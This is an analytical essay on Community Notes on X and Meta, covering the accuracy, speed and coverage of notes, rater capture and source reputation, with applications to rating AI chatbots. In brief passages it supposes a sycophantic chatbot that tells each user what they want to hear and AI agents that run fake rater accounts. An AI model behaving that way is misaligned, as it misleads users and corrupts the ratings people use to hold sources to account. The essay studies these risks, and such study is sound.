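These studies tested news articles and social media posts, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork. A lay crowd should do well with errors that anyone can check by opening a page or two, such as an invented quotation, a court case that does not exist, or an old photograph described as new. The chatbot's answer about warfarin and ibuprofen is probably one of these errors too. Raters without medical training could compare it with a patient leaflet that warns against the combination, but only if they could see the answer.

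Crowds have a much harder time catching plausible errors that take an hour to find. An AI summary of a drug trial might report every number correctly but omit that the trial excluded people over 65. Few volunteers would read the trial to check, and those who did might not judge it well. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) describes a test on 50 climate articles in which panels of up to 25 lay workers tracked scientists' ratings less closely than three journalists did. Paying raters to search for evidence might narrow that gap, as it did for news articles, but it would cost more than using volunteers.

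A crowd would also struggle to judge a chatbot's account of an explosion that happened an hour ago, because there may be no trustworthy report to compare it with. When experts disagree, for example about how to read an economic forecast, even professional judgments don't provide a clear standard of accuracy. Allen's crowds did noticeably worse on the articles that had split the fact-checkers. Raters who check claims one at a time would miss a chatbot that manipulates its users with true claims.

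## Do corrections arrive in time, and how much do they reach?

If raters approve an accurate note on the old bombing footage, how much good it does depends on how many people have yet to see the video and what they do after seeing the note. Researchers have measured both on X. They have also begun to measure how many doubtful posts never get a note. The lack of notes on these posts limits the system more than anything that happens after a note appears.

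### What happens to a post after it gets a note

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 on which volunteers had proposed notes. They recorded views, likes, replies and reposts every five minutes. X displayed notes on 6,757 of the posts. Noted posts tend to be more popular, and engagement with every post slows as it ages, so a simple comparison of posts with and without notes would mislead. The researchers therefore built a stand-in for each noted post to compare it against.

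For each of those noted posts, a computer built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of posts whose notes never passed that had grown in the same way in the hours before the note. If 60% of post A plus 40% of post B matched the noted post up to that moment, the same mixture afterwards shows roughly how the post would have fared without the note. The table compares noted posts with their synthetic controls 48 hours after the note appeared.

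| Measure | Change in activity after the note | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The second column is much smaller because most of the activity came before the note. Dividing the second column by the first gives the share of activity still to come when the note appeared, which was only about a quarter of a post's expected reposts (11.6 / 46.1) and two fifths of its expected views.

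Notes also reduce sharing far more than they reduce views. The average noted post had 2.73 million views, compared with an estimated 2.89 million without the note. Slaughter and colleagues warn that people who see a false claim may come to believe it later, even if they doubted it at first. Some users may also have become reluctant to endorse the post in public without changing their opinion of it.

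The notes shortened chains of reposts by more than the fall in volume would explain. This may be because they mainly deterred people who saw the post through reposts, and had less effect on the author's own followers. Notes reduced reposts by 46% to 51% for posts with pictures or video, compared with 38% for text alone, which is encouraging for the bombing footage.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, found a bigger effect in a bigger sample. Across 237,180 posts that users had reposted more than 431 million times, notes cut subsequent reposts by an average of 61.2%. They used a difference-in-differences design, pairing noted posts with posts that had similar authors and content but no displayed note, and comparing how reposting changed in each group after the note appeared.

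Suppose the noted posts fall from 30 reposts per quarter of an hour to 6, while their partners fall from 30 to 15. Ageing alone seems to halve the rate, so the noted posts would have been expected to get 15 without a note. They got 6, which is 60% fewer, and the method counts that difference as the note's effect.

The design assumes that the two groups would have slowed down in parallel without the note. The study's preprint, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), reports that they did so in the hours before the note appeared. Neither design can fully rule out an outside event that coincides with the note, such as a newspaper exposing the false claim in the same hour. But when Slaughter and colleagues pretended that each note had appeared an hour early, they found no effect in that hour, so the fall does seem to start with the note.

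The 46% and 61% estimates are closer than they look, partly because their samples cover different periods. For the four months in which the samples overlap, Chuai's team estimated reductions of between 46% and 55%. Notes seem to have become more effective later. The preprint estimates a reduction of about 25% in each of the programme's first two months and 70% near the end of the sample, in mid-2024. It also followed each post for only 36 hours, which leaves out the slowest and least useful notes.

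*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no effect on total engagement with misleading posts after Twitter introduced notes. Borenstein and colleagues call this curious, since some of the same researchers produced the 61% figure. The result is compatible with the two earlier ones, though it seems to contradict them, because a note can halve the spread that remains after it appears and still barely change the total if little remains. The roll-out study also dates from July 2023, so it covers only the programme's early months, when notes were weaker.

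### How late notes are

Slaughter and colleagues divided their noted posts into four equal groups by how long the note took.

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get quick notes may differ from the others in ways that exaggerate this pattern, but part of it arises because much of the reposting happens early. Noted posts collect half of their first 36 hours' reposts in about 6 hours, according to the preprint by Chuai and colleagues. A note that arrives after 47 hours may even backfire a little. Posts with notes that late got fewer new likes than their stand-ins, but 13.6% more new views and 27% more new replies, perhaps because the note drew attention to something people had forgotten.

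Published figures for the typical delay range from about seven hours to nearly three days, mainly because they measure different things. The preprint measures from the time of the post and reports a median of 18.1 hours and a mean of 61.4 hours, which is higher because some notes arrive very late. De la Fuente and colleagues also measured from the time of the post and found a median of 15.6 hours for the year to March 2025.

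The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about content, gives two more average delays in its *Community Notes Policy Advisory Opinion* of March 2026. One is 65.7 hours, counted from the post, and the other is 26 hours, probably counted from the writing of the note. The median time from the post is the most useful figure for judging harm, and it has stayed between about 15 and 21 hours.

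A correction is delayed while volunteers write a note and again while raters approve it. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied posts from the spring of 2025 that users had asked Grok about. When volunteers wrote notes on a post, the first typically came 10 hours after the post, and when raters approved a note, it typically became public 21 hours after the post. AI note writers can shorten only the time it takes to write a note.

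### How many doubtful posts get a note

Most sources put the share of notes that are published between 8% and 10%. X's public data for 1 October 2026 contain 3,133,544 notes, of which 267,540 (8.5%) had "Helpful" status. In about a fifth of the notes, the writer vouches for the post, so those notes could never appear. Without them, the rate is 10.6%. Meta reported a rate of about 6% in September 2025, according to the Oversight Board.

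None of these figures measures how many false posts get corrected. If ten volunteers each write a note on the same post and X publishes only one, the publication rate is 10%, even though the post has been corrected. False posts with no notes aren't counted. Measuring coverage requires a list of posts chosen independently of the notes.

Wack and Warren collected 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. They started with a 10% random sample of replies that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true", then excluded any questioned posts that had since disappeared or were themselves replies. They looked up the remaining posts in the October release of the notes data, by which time volunteers had had at least seven months to respond.

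Volunteers had proposed at least one note on 4,565 of the posts (15.6%), and X was displaying a note on 968 (3.3%). More popular posts were only a little more likely to display a note, and the posts that did had 5.3% of all the likes.

Many of these posts didn't need a correction. Among those that Grok judged false, 25.7% had a note proposed by volunteers and 7.0% had a displayed one, so most of the proposed notes never reached the public. Posts with a proposed note drew 49.1% of the likes on the posts judged false, and posts with a displayed note drew 11.1%.

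The study relies on Grok's verdicts, which are an imperfect standard, and people who question a post in public may not choose typical posts. It also leaves out deleted posts, which makes coverage look somewhat worse, because authors are more likely to delete a post after it gets a note. Still, at least one reader doubted each of these posts enough to ask about it, and nearly all of them had no public note from the crowd.

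X has not displayed notes that vouch for a post since March 2022, when Twitter stopped giving them a status because raters often marked them as unnecessary. Wack and Warren inspected the scoring code in August 2026 and found that a filter still removes these notes before the algorithm can publish them, however well people rate them. On the posts in the study, 60.6% of ratings on vouching notes were "Helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. According to its documentation, X plans to allow vouching notes eventually. Professional fact-checkers also rarely confirm claims, and only 8% of the verdicts in a collection of about 118,000 checks were "true".

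### Politics and emergencies

Many of the notes written on political posts are never displayed. In Wack and Warren's sample, volunteers wrote notes on 20.2% of the posts about politics and government, but X displayed a note on only 2.7%. For technology posts, the figures were 15.2% and 5.1%. A technology post with a proposed note was therefore about two and a half times as likely as a political one to have a note displayed.

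De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) examined the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 American election that had the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and within X's standards, and X had published two of those. The posts left without a published note included claims that Donald Trump had won in 2020. The sample is small and the researchers relied on their own judgement, but the bridging algorithm would produce this outcome when one camp is strongly attached to a falsehood.

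About half of the published notes that ISD sorted by topic were about "soft" subjects such as entertainment and lifestyle. Even among notes on conspiracy theories, most were about fringe beliefs like a flat earth or a faked moon landing, and fewer were about theories with a large political following.

Emergencies are also difficult because many false posts appear at once and people act on them within hours. ISD collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the United States in autumn 2024. Together they had more than 111 million views. Five got a public note, after a median wait of 46 hours. Half of the other posts had proposed notes that never gathered enough helpful ratings. After the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024, notes appeared on just over a fifth of 50 popular posts that made false claims about the gunman.

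X lets any user request a note, to try to direct volunteers to the posts that worry people most. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) compared 558,190 requests with the same number of notes from the year to May 2025. The posts users asked about averaged 4.8 million views, and the posts volunteers wrote notes on averaged 2.2 million, so volunteers were covering less prominent posts than users wanted.

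Requests for notes make the best writers respond faster but add few notes. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests each. Volunteers proposed notes on 53.6% of these posts, but the researchers estimated that requests prompted only about an eighth of this note-writing. Among the requested posts, those about politics were less likely to get a note.

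### Grok answers in a minute, but few people see it

Grok usually replies before the crowd's note appears. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok's median response time was 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. Only 5.7% of displayed notes appeared before anyone asked. Grok had given about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note.

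When volunteers wrote notes on these posts, the first note typically came half an hour after the first question to Grok, and nearly half the time it came before that question. Most of the hours after the first note were spent waiting for ratings.

Grok's speed is less useful to other readers. Bobek and colleagues looked at 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about, for any reason. Requests to verify a claim typically came six hours after the post, when much of its audience had already seen it. The median reply from Grok got 44 views, while posts that ended up with a public note averaged 4.2 million views. A note arrives late but appears under the post, where everyone can see it, whereas Grok's reply is easy to miss in the thread.

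Bobek and colleagues found notes on even fewer posts than Wack and Warren did. X had displayed a note on 635 posts, or 0.9% of their sample, which included jokes, image requests and idle chat. The share was 2.2% for posts that people had asked Grok to verify.

A quick answer is also useful only if it is right. In a study by Renault and colleagues that Wack and Warren cite, an older version of Grok, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of verdicts, nearly as often as the professionals agreed with each other (59.3%). Wack and Warren had another AI system, Perplexity, check a sample of Grok's more recent answers. Among the claims Perplexity could settle, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of Grok's "false" ones, though the two systems may share the same mistakes.

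Readers often couldn't check Grok's answers for themselves, because only 30% named a source or gave a link. Volunteers do little to check Grok either, since its answers appear as replies, which they seldom annotate. Wack and Warren found 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok about, and only one had a displayed note.

### From one post to the whole platform

A rough calculation shows how these losses combine. Let *p* be the share of a post's spread that happens before the note, *e* the cut in what remains, and *c* the share of all false posts that get a note, counting popular posts more heavily. The reduction in the total spread of false posts is then:

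c × (1 − p) × e

Suppose 80% of a false post's spread comes before the note, and the note halves the rest. The post's lifetime spread then falls by 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. If one false post in ten gets a note, the total spread of false posts falls by 0.1 × 10% = 1%. All three inputs are illustrative round numbers not far from the measured values above.

| Illustrative case | Spread before the note | Cut in the rest | False posts with a note | Fall in total spread |
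|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Faster notes | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3% |
| Wider coverage | 80% | 50% | 30% | 3% |
| Both | 40% | 50% | 30% | 9% |
| An instant note on every false post | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

This explains how a note can have a large effect on one post while the programme has very little effect across the platform. It also suggests that X would gain little by making notes more persuasive and much more by displaying more of them sooner.

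The formula leaves out some benefits. Authors who delete a post after it gets a note stop its spread completely, and a reader who believes a note benefits even if the post's numbers don't change. The formula also leaves out a possible harm. In an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, which Wack and Warren cite, labels on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the unlabelled ones. If nine in ten false posts have no note, this effect could cancel part of the gain. Slaughter and colleagues had no way to test for it on X.

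With AI sources, *p* depends on whether people are judging a single answer or the model that gave it. For the chatbot's answer about warfarin and ibuprofen, *p* is 100%, but the model may repeat the mistake to other patients for months. If it did so at a steady rate for 90 days, a public warning on the second day would come before about 98% of the cases. A crowd judging the model could therefore take as long as Community Notes does and still act before most of the cases, provided that the warning reached the model's users and the company had not replaced the model in the meantime.

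### The Oversight Board's warning and Meta's reply

Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when expanding its notes programme beyond the United States. The Board replied in March 2026 that notes could improve debate if they were fast and numerous enough. But it had "serious doubts" that they could currently deal with harmful misinformation, because they came late, few reached the public, and they depended on reliable reporting from elsewhere.

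The Board was most concerned about speed in emergencies. It advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, where false claims can lead to violence before anyone has rated a note, and where it also feared manipulation by armed groups. It urged caution around elections because voters may act on a false claim before the correction appears.

One of the Board's examples came from the riots that followed the 2024 killings in Southport, England. Researchers looked at five prominent X accounts that spread false information during the riots. The accounts posted 1,060 times at the height of the riots, and one of those posts got a note. The posts may not all have been false, so the failure rate is unknown, but the accounts had more than 430 million views.

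Nearly all of the Board's evidence came from X. Meta gave the Board some figures in confidence, including the average time its raters take to agree, so the public can't compare the two companies. The Board asked Meta to publish data equivalent to X's. It also repeated an earlier request that Meta continually compare community notes with professional fact-checks for speed, accuracy and volume in situations that threaten public safety. Meta told the Board that it had no special provisions for changing or suspending notes during a crisis.

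The Board did not reject notes altogether. It observed that the low publication rate may result from a deliberately high standard, and that notes may be the only correction available in places with few fact-checkers. It also pointed out that fact-checkers never review most of the posts in their queues on Meta's platforms.

Meta said in *Community Notes PAO*, a page last updated in June 2026, that it would implement the Board's recommendation "in part". It promised to report on its progress and on the criteria it uses to choose countries, and said it would consider delaying launches during elections. It set no target for how quickly notes should appear or how many false posts should get them.

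## Can a faction or a network of fake accounts capture the ratings?

A group has captured the ratings when it can decide which notes the public sees, whatever other raters think. This could be worse than late or missing notes, which leave false claims uncorrected, because a captured system would present one group's opinion as the judgement of all raters. Sincere partisans might capture the ratings without meaning to, because they judge the other side more harshly than their own. A few volunteers who rate far more than everyone else might also do so unintentionally. Organised groups might do it on purpose, with real supporters or fake accounts.

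### Partisans mostly check the other side

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied who fact-checked whom in the Birdwatch pilot, where participants could annotate any tweet. According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's. Both groups also rated notes by their own side helpful more often, as the table shows.

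| Rater | Notes by Democrats | Notes by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republicans | 25.9% | 87.1% |

Rand argued that the programme could still work because two sides that look for each other's falsehoods police each other. Professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the tweets that participants had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed with the flag in 86% of cases. This test is lenient because only one fact-checker had to agree, but the result suggests that most of the tweets partisans flagged were worth checking.

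Twitter introduced the bridging algorithm in March 2022 and told raters about it in a banner on the rating page. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) studied contributors' ratings around the change and concluded, in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, that it reduced polarisation. However, in data up to June 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71.2% of notes fell on the same side of the political divide as their author, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Volunteers still choose which posts to examine, since bridging only controls which notes appear.

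### Why do Republicans' posts get more notes?

Earlier research cited in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) found that contributors flag Republicans' posts as misleading more often than Democrats'. The volunteers may be biased, or Republicans may share more false material, and there is some evidence for both explanations.

The pilot supports the first explanation, since Democrats focused on their opponents more than Republicans did. Uneven attention can produce a gap even if every note is correct. Suppose each party's supporters post 1,000 false claims, and volunteers investigate 300 of the Republican claims and 150 of the Democratic ones. Fair-minded raters could approve every resulting note, and the Republican claims would still have twice as many notes.

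Research on what people share supports the second explanation. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) found that Republican politicians tended to share lower-quality information than Democrats. The gap was mostly in messages that appealed to belief and intuition, and it nearly closed when Republicans appealed to evidence. *Partisan Asymmetries in Exposure to Misinformation* (2022) found that ordinary users who shared more conservative websites also shared more misinformation. But the correlation was only about 0.2, and more extreme liberals were also more prone to share misinformation.

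Studies like these usually grade the websites people link to, so anyone who distrusts the graders will distrust the results. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) found only a small gap between mainstream conservative politicians and their left-wing counterparts in Germany and the United Kingdom, which is some evidence against the idea that such grades simply penalise conservatives. All three studies are from 2022, though, and the platform and its users have changed a good deal since.

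Under the bridging algorithm, bias among Democrats alone could not get a note published. Nudo and colleagues report that neither biased raters nor the make-up of X's user base fully explains the gap. Uneven attention and a real difference probably both contribute, but we can't tell from these studies how much each does. This matters for source reputation because a count of notes partly measures how closely volunteers were watching. An AI model with many critics would collect more notes than an equally unreliable model that nobody checked.

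### What a single political line misses

The algorithm guards against factions only along the one division among raters that it has learned. Andreou and Sirivianos found that raters also divide over what seems to be trust in institutions, and that notes that split them this way are much less likely to appear.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the second line merely separates notes about vaccines or the war in Ukraine from notes about everything else. They removed all the notes they had classed under those two subjects, estimated each rater's two positions from other topics, and used those positions to predict how the same people had rated the removed notes. On both subjects, the second position improved the predictions more than the left-right position did. Raters therefore hold a second viewpoint across topics, although the test does not prove that "trust in institutions" is the right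 name for it.

A note might cite a health agency to correct a claim about vaccine injuries. Raters on the left and right who trust the agency like the note, and those who distrust it don't. With only a left-right line to place raters on, the algorithm finds little political division and middling support, so it gives the note a low score. It doesn't record that one identifiable group of raters found the note helpful.

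It isn't obvious what X should do about this. If it required agreement along both lines, it would publish even fewer notes, but if it accepted agreement along either, it would publish some that should be rejected. Adding the second line to the model without changing the publication rule would not help these notes, because their scores are low with or without it.

Measuring disagreement along a single line can also let a bad note through. The Oversight Board warned that two large groups may disagree about most things but share a prejudice against a minority. If both approve a note that maligns the minority, the algorithm counts this as agreement across a divide. A consortium of South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence of majorities dominating notes in India, where divisions of caste, religion and language overlap. The Board could not tell how common the problem was.

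### A few people cast most of the ratings

Nudo and colleagues analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people, from January 2021 to December 2025. About 20% of the raters gave 80% of the ratings, and heavy raters kept returning to the same targets. In a sample of posts by accounts with a known party leaning, the number of different accounts whose posts a typical rater dealt with levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 if raters had spread their attention at random.

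A large membership therefore doesn't guarantee many independent judges. Mündges makes a similar point about Meta's 1.4 million contributors, who average about 0.036 published notes each. If a few people write most of those notes, as happens on X, the membership figure means little.

The busiest tenth of raters were more polarised than the rest and leaned Republican, while raters as a whole leaned slightly Democratic. Nudo and colleagues inferred these leanings from raters' behaviour, on a scale from −1 (Democratic) to +1 (Republican). Approving a note that corrects a Republican moves a rater towards −1, and approving one that corrects a Democrat moves them towards +1. A fair rater can therefore score as partisan. For example, a rater who saw 30 sound notes correcting Republicans and 10 correcting Democrats, and approved them all, would score (10 − 30) / 40 = −0.5.

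Nudo and colleagues tested how much the most active raters matter by deleting their ratings and rerunning X's algorithm. Without the top ten, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their "Helpful" status, and 7,768 rejected notes were no longer rejected.

Ten people clearly have a lot of influence, but the experiment doesn't show that they have captured the ratings. The scoring formula holds back notes with few ratings, so some notes would disappear if any group of busy volunteers left. Deleting the same number of ratings from ordinary users would show how much of the effect comes from volume alone. The rerun also reopened old notes that X had already locked.

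Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting each person's activity or giving the busiest raters less weight. Either change would spread influence more widely, but it would also take away ratings when many good notes already fail because they get too few.

### How coordinated raters can suppress notes

With real ratings, researchers can't be sure which notes deserved to pass or who rated in bad faith. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, assigned each note a true helpfulness and political position, and generated about 1.8 million ratings in a pattern that matched X's. They could then compare the algorithm's decisions with each note's true helpfulness.

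Some simulated raters were saboteurs. They rated poor notes honestly, but when a note was good enough to publish, they swapped their chances of marking it "Helpful" and "Not Helpful". In one version of the simulation, they did this to every good note, without coordinating. When they made up about 12% of raters, the algorithm published no good notes.

In the coordinated version, the saboteurs targeted only good notes from one political side. The attack began to harm these notes when about 5% of raters were saboteurs, and at about 20% the algorithm suppressed every targeted note that deserved to pass. The publication rate for all notes from the targeted side fell from around 20% to 1%, while the rate for the other side rose slightly.

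The untargeted notes survived because the saboteurs rated them honestly. Under the simulation's settings, about 38% of notes deserved publication and the coordinated saboteurs targeted half of those, so they rated roughly four notes in five honestly. The programme would still seem to work to a casual observer.

X screens raters by comparing their ratings with the provisional results, which should catch saboteurs. In the version where saboteurs didn't coordinate, the screening caught most of them while they were few. Above about 12%, their ratings changed the provisional results, so the saboteurs no longer seemed to disagree with those results.

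Saboteurs needed to make up between 5% and 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they mainly rated notes from one side. Even when all raters were honest and unpolarised, the algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of the good notes.

A fifth of X's raters would be about 260,000 people, more than most campaigns could recruit. But the simulation assigned raters to notes at random, while a real group can choose which notes to rate. The Telegram subscribers who voted down the note about Jacqueline Kennedy were surely far fewer than a fifth of all raters. On the other hand, the simulated platform never investigated or banned anyone. The 20% figure is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the algorithm than of how many raters an attack on X would need.

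Attackers may also want to promote notes. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and on X's Community Notes team, found that coordinated groups can fake agreement between camps on some notes. X has deployed defences against this.

Outsiders have also proposed defences. Goyal and colleagues tested their quality-weighted model by altering the records of some of X's active raters so that these raters voted by party, voted at random or approved every note. With 1,000 corrupted raters, the model gave them about half the weight of honest ones. But these raters misbehaved all the time, and one who rated four notes in five honestly should be harder to detect.

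Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in the publication of one side's notes. The algorithm's estimates of which side a note belongs to can be inaccurate, so a platform would need another way to classify notes. As Laprevotte points out, nobody has formally worked out what bridging guarantees, so researchers discover its weaknesses only through experiments like these.

### Countries with organised disinformation networks

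In some countries, governments or political groups already run large networks of deceptive accounts. The Oversight Board advised Meta to leave these countries out of the initial expansion of its notes programme. It recommended adding them only after tests, including simulated attacks, showed that the safeguards worked. The Board also said Meta should consider whether the people behind a network intend to manipulate public information and have the skill to do so on a large scale.

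The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression share the Board's concern. Both warned in 2025 that hostile forces could capture community notes, according to Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout*. The article also notes that the Board's advice does not bind Meta.

Small communities of raters may be especially vulnerable to capture. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.3 million. The Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. Ten organised raters could therefore supply half the ratings on a typical Greek note. They would still have to get past the algorithm and X's other checks, but they would face much less opposition than on a popular English-language post.

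Meta told the Board that it monitors contributors' behaviour for signs of gaming and had found no coordinated manipulation so far. It lets people in from its waiting list gradually and at random, which makes it harder for a group to join at the same time and converge on a post. The Board said it could not tell whether these safeguards matched the scale of the threat. It also worried that attackers would have two weeks to vote down a published note before its status locked.

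Meta's Latin American trial covers sixteen countries, including El Salvador and Venezuela (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America*). The Oversight Board's co-chairs wrote in *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026) that the risk factors the Board had identified, including disinformation networks, "certainly exist" in some of the test countries. They had not yet received Meta's promised report on how it would choose where to launch.

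*Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Meta is continuing professional fact-checking during the trial. The notes are still hidden from the public, so a captured system could do little damage. But the trial is also a weak test of resistance to manipulation, because a propaganda network gains little by corrupting hidden notes and may wait until they are public.

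### Cheap AI accounts and commercial motives

Much of the cost of a Sybil attack used to be the work of making each fake account behave like a person. If this takes ten minutes a day for six months, each account needs about 30 hours of work. At $10 an hour, the labour for 1,000 accounts would cost $300,000. If an AI agent could do the same work for $5 an account, the 1,000 accounts would cost $5,000. These prices are illustrative, but the Oversight Board does expect AI agents to make it easier to create and manage many accounts.

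A waiting period is a much weaker barrier when software can maintain the fake accounts until it ends. The attacker still has to obtain phone numbers and avoid detection, and a platform could also demand proof that each rater is a distinct person. Meta's search for suspicious patterns may also become less effective if AI can give each fake account different interests and habits.

The likely attackers also change when volunteers judge an AI company's product. Twitter designed the bridging algorithm with political factions in mind, but a company's employees, investors and loyal customers would include people on the left and the right. Suppose volunteers kept a public record of mistakes by the chatbot that gave the bad advice about warfarin. If the company's supporters voted down accurate notes about the chatbot, the algorithm would detect no political split and would treat the notes as unhelpful.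 If they approved a flattering note, the algorithm would count their support as agreement between political opponents. A competitor could use the same method to damage the chatbot's record.

A company with millions of paying customers would have the money and a lasting reason to do this. The same temptation exists wherever votes rank AI models or agents leave feedback about each other. None of the studies above looked for commercial manipulation, so they can't show whether it already happens.

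X has the same conflict of interest as Meta and Google, because its Community Notes team is part of xAI, the company behind Grok. The staff who look for fake raters therefore work for a company whose product those raters may judge. Outsiders can check the scoring only while X keeps publishing the ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the data X released in early July 2026 had only about a quarter as many usable ratings as the release three weeks earlier.

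## Do sources pay a price for being wrong?

Even when no faction controls the ratings, a published note applies to only one post. The account that posted the two-year-old bombing footage can post another fake the next morning, and whether it does may depend on what it lost after the first note. Readers might trust the account less or unfollow it, and the platform might show its posts to fewer people. A source that expects such losses has a reason to check its facts before posting. But readers can mark a source down only for errors they hear about, and they sometimes mark it down for accurate posts.

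### Readers reward agreement

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005), Gentzkow and Shapiro modelled a market in which readers don't know how good a news outlet is and judge it partly by whether its reports seem plausible. An outlet that wants to look good therefore slants its reports towards what its readers already believe. It can do so even when the slant leaves everyone, including readers, worse off.

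Suppose a reader thinks a town's tap water is 80% likely to be safe (A) and 20% likely to be contaminated (B). The reader also thinks the local news site is equally likely to be good, meaning it is always right, or bad, meaning it picks A or B by coin toss.

A good site would report contamination only if it were real, which the reader thinks is 20% likely. A bad site would report it half the time. So if the site reports B, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is a good one:

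(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 29%

If it reports A, the chance is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 62%

The site's standing therefore falls from 50% to 29% when it reports contamination, before anyone has tested the water. If a laboratory later confirms the report, the site's standing rises to 67%, because a good site was certain to report the contamination and a bad one had a 50% chance of doing so. If the report proves wrong, the site's standing falls to zero, because good sites in this example never make mistakes.

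| The site reports | Standing before the truth is known | If the water proves safe | If it proves contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 62% | 67% | 0% |
| B: contaminated | 29% | 0% | 67% |

Now suppose the site's editor knows that the water is contaminated and cares only about the site's standing. Let *q* be the chance that readers will learn the truth. Reporting contamination gives an expected standing of 0.67*q* + 0.29(1 − *q*), and calling the water safe gives 0.62(1 − *q*). Honesty gives the higher expected standing only if *q* is above about 33%. This threshold depends on how wary readers are, because readers who suspected the editor of flattering them would give less credit for agreement. But unless readers are likely enough to learn the truth, a source gains more standing by agreeing with them than by being accurate. Gentzkow and Shapiro similarly predict less bias when readers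 get independent evidence, and they find that competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce bias.

Community Notes provide independent evidence only against posts, because X does not display notes that vouch for them. A site that correctly reported contamination would therefore stay at 29% rather than rise to 67%. If readers draw no conclusion from a missing note, the site in this example would do better by being honest only if notes exposed more than 54% of agreeable falsehoods (1 − 0.29/0.62, calculated before rounding). In Wack and Warren's sample, X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false.

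The same report can also raise a source's standing with one audience and lower it with another. A reader who already thought the water was 80% likely to be contaminated would raise the site's standing to 62% after reading report B. An outlet must choose which audience to please, but a sycophantic chatbot can agree with each user separately.

### Authors delete some posts but carry on posting

Community Notes put some pressure on authors. *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, by Gao, Zhang and Rui, tested whether public notes lead authors to delete their posts. It used a regression discontinuity design, comparing posts whose notes scored just above X's publication threshold with posts whose notes fell just short. The two groups should be much alike, except that the public can see the first group's notes. According to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*,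 the study covered 264,600 posts from the summer of 2024 and early 2025, and found that authors were 32% more likely to delete a post when its note was public.

Chuai and colleagues' study of reposts applied the same method to 36,136 posts from 2022 to 2024 and found that a displayed note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. Odds compare deleted posts with kept ones, so the share of posts deleted rises by less than that. In the preprint's raw figures, authors deleted 9.8% of posts without a displayed note and 17.3% of posts with one, an increase of about 77%. This is still much bigger than the Rochester estimate. Authors may have grown used to notes by 2024, but the two samples also differ in other ways. Either way, most authors leave noted posts up, and in the preprint's data about five in six stayed online.

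Gao and colleagues attribute the deletions mainly to social pressure and concern for reputation. They found that verified users, who may have more standing to lose, were particularly quick to delete. Some authors may instead have deleted their posts because they learned they were wrong. The comparison at the threshold cannot easily separate these explanations, because an author who isn't a contributor normally sees the note only when everyone else does.

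Deletion also removes the note from public view, so someone who later scrolls through the account will find no trace of the mistake. An author who deletes every corrected post could therefore look more reliable than one who leaves the corrections up.

What a source posts after receiving a note is a better test of whether notes change its behavior. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts. They compared these accounts with similar ones whose posts had notes proposed but never shown to the public. After an account's first displayed note, its number of original posts changed by −0.1% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%). Later notes made no detectable difference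 either, which matters because the roughly 36% of corrected accounts with more than one noted post received 76% of the corrections.

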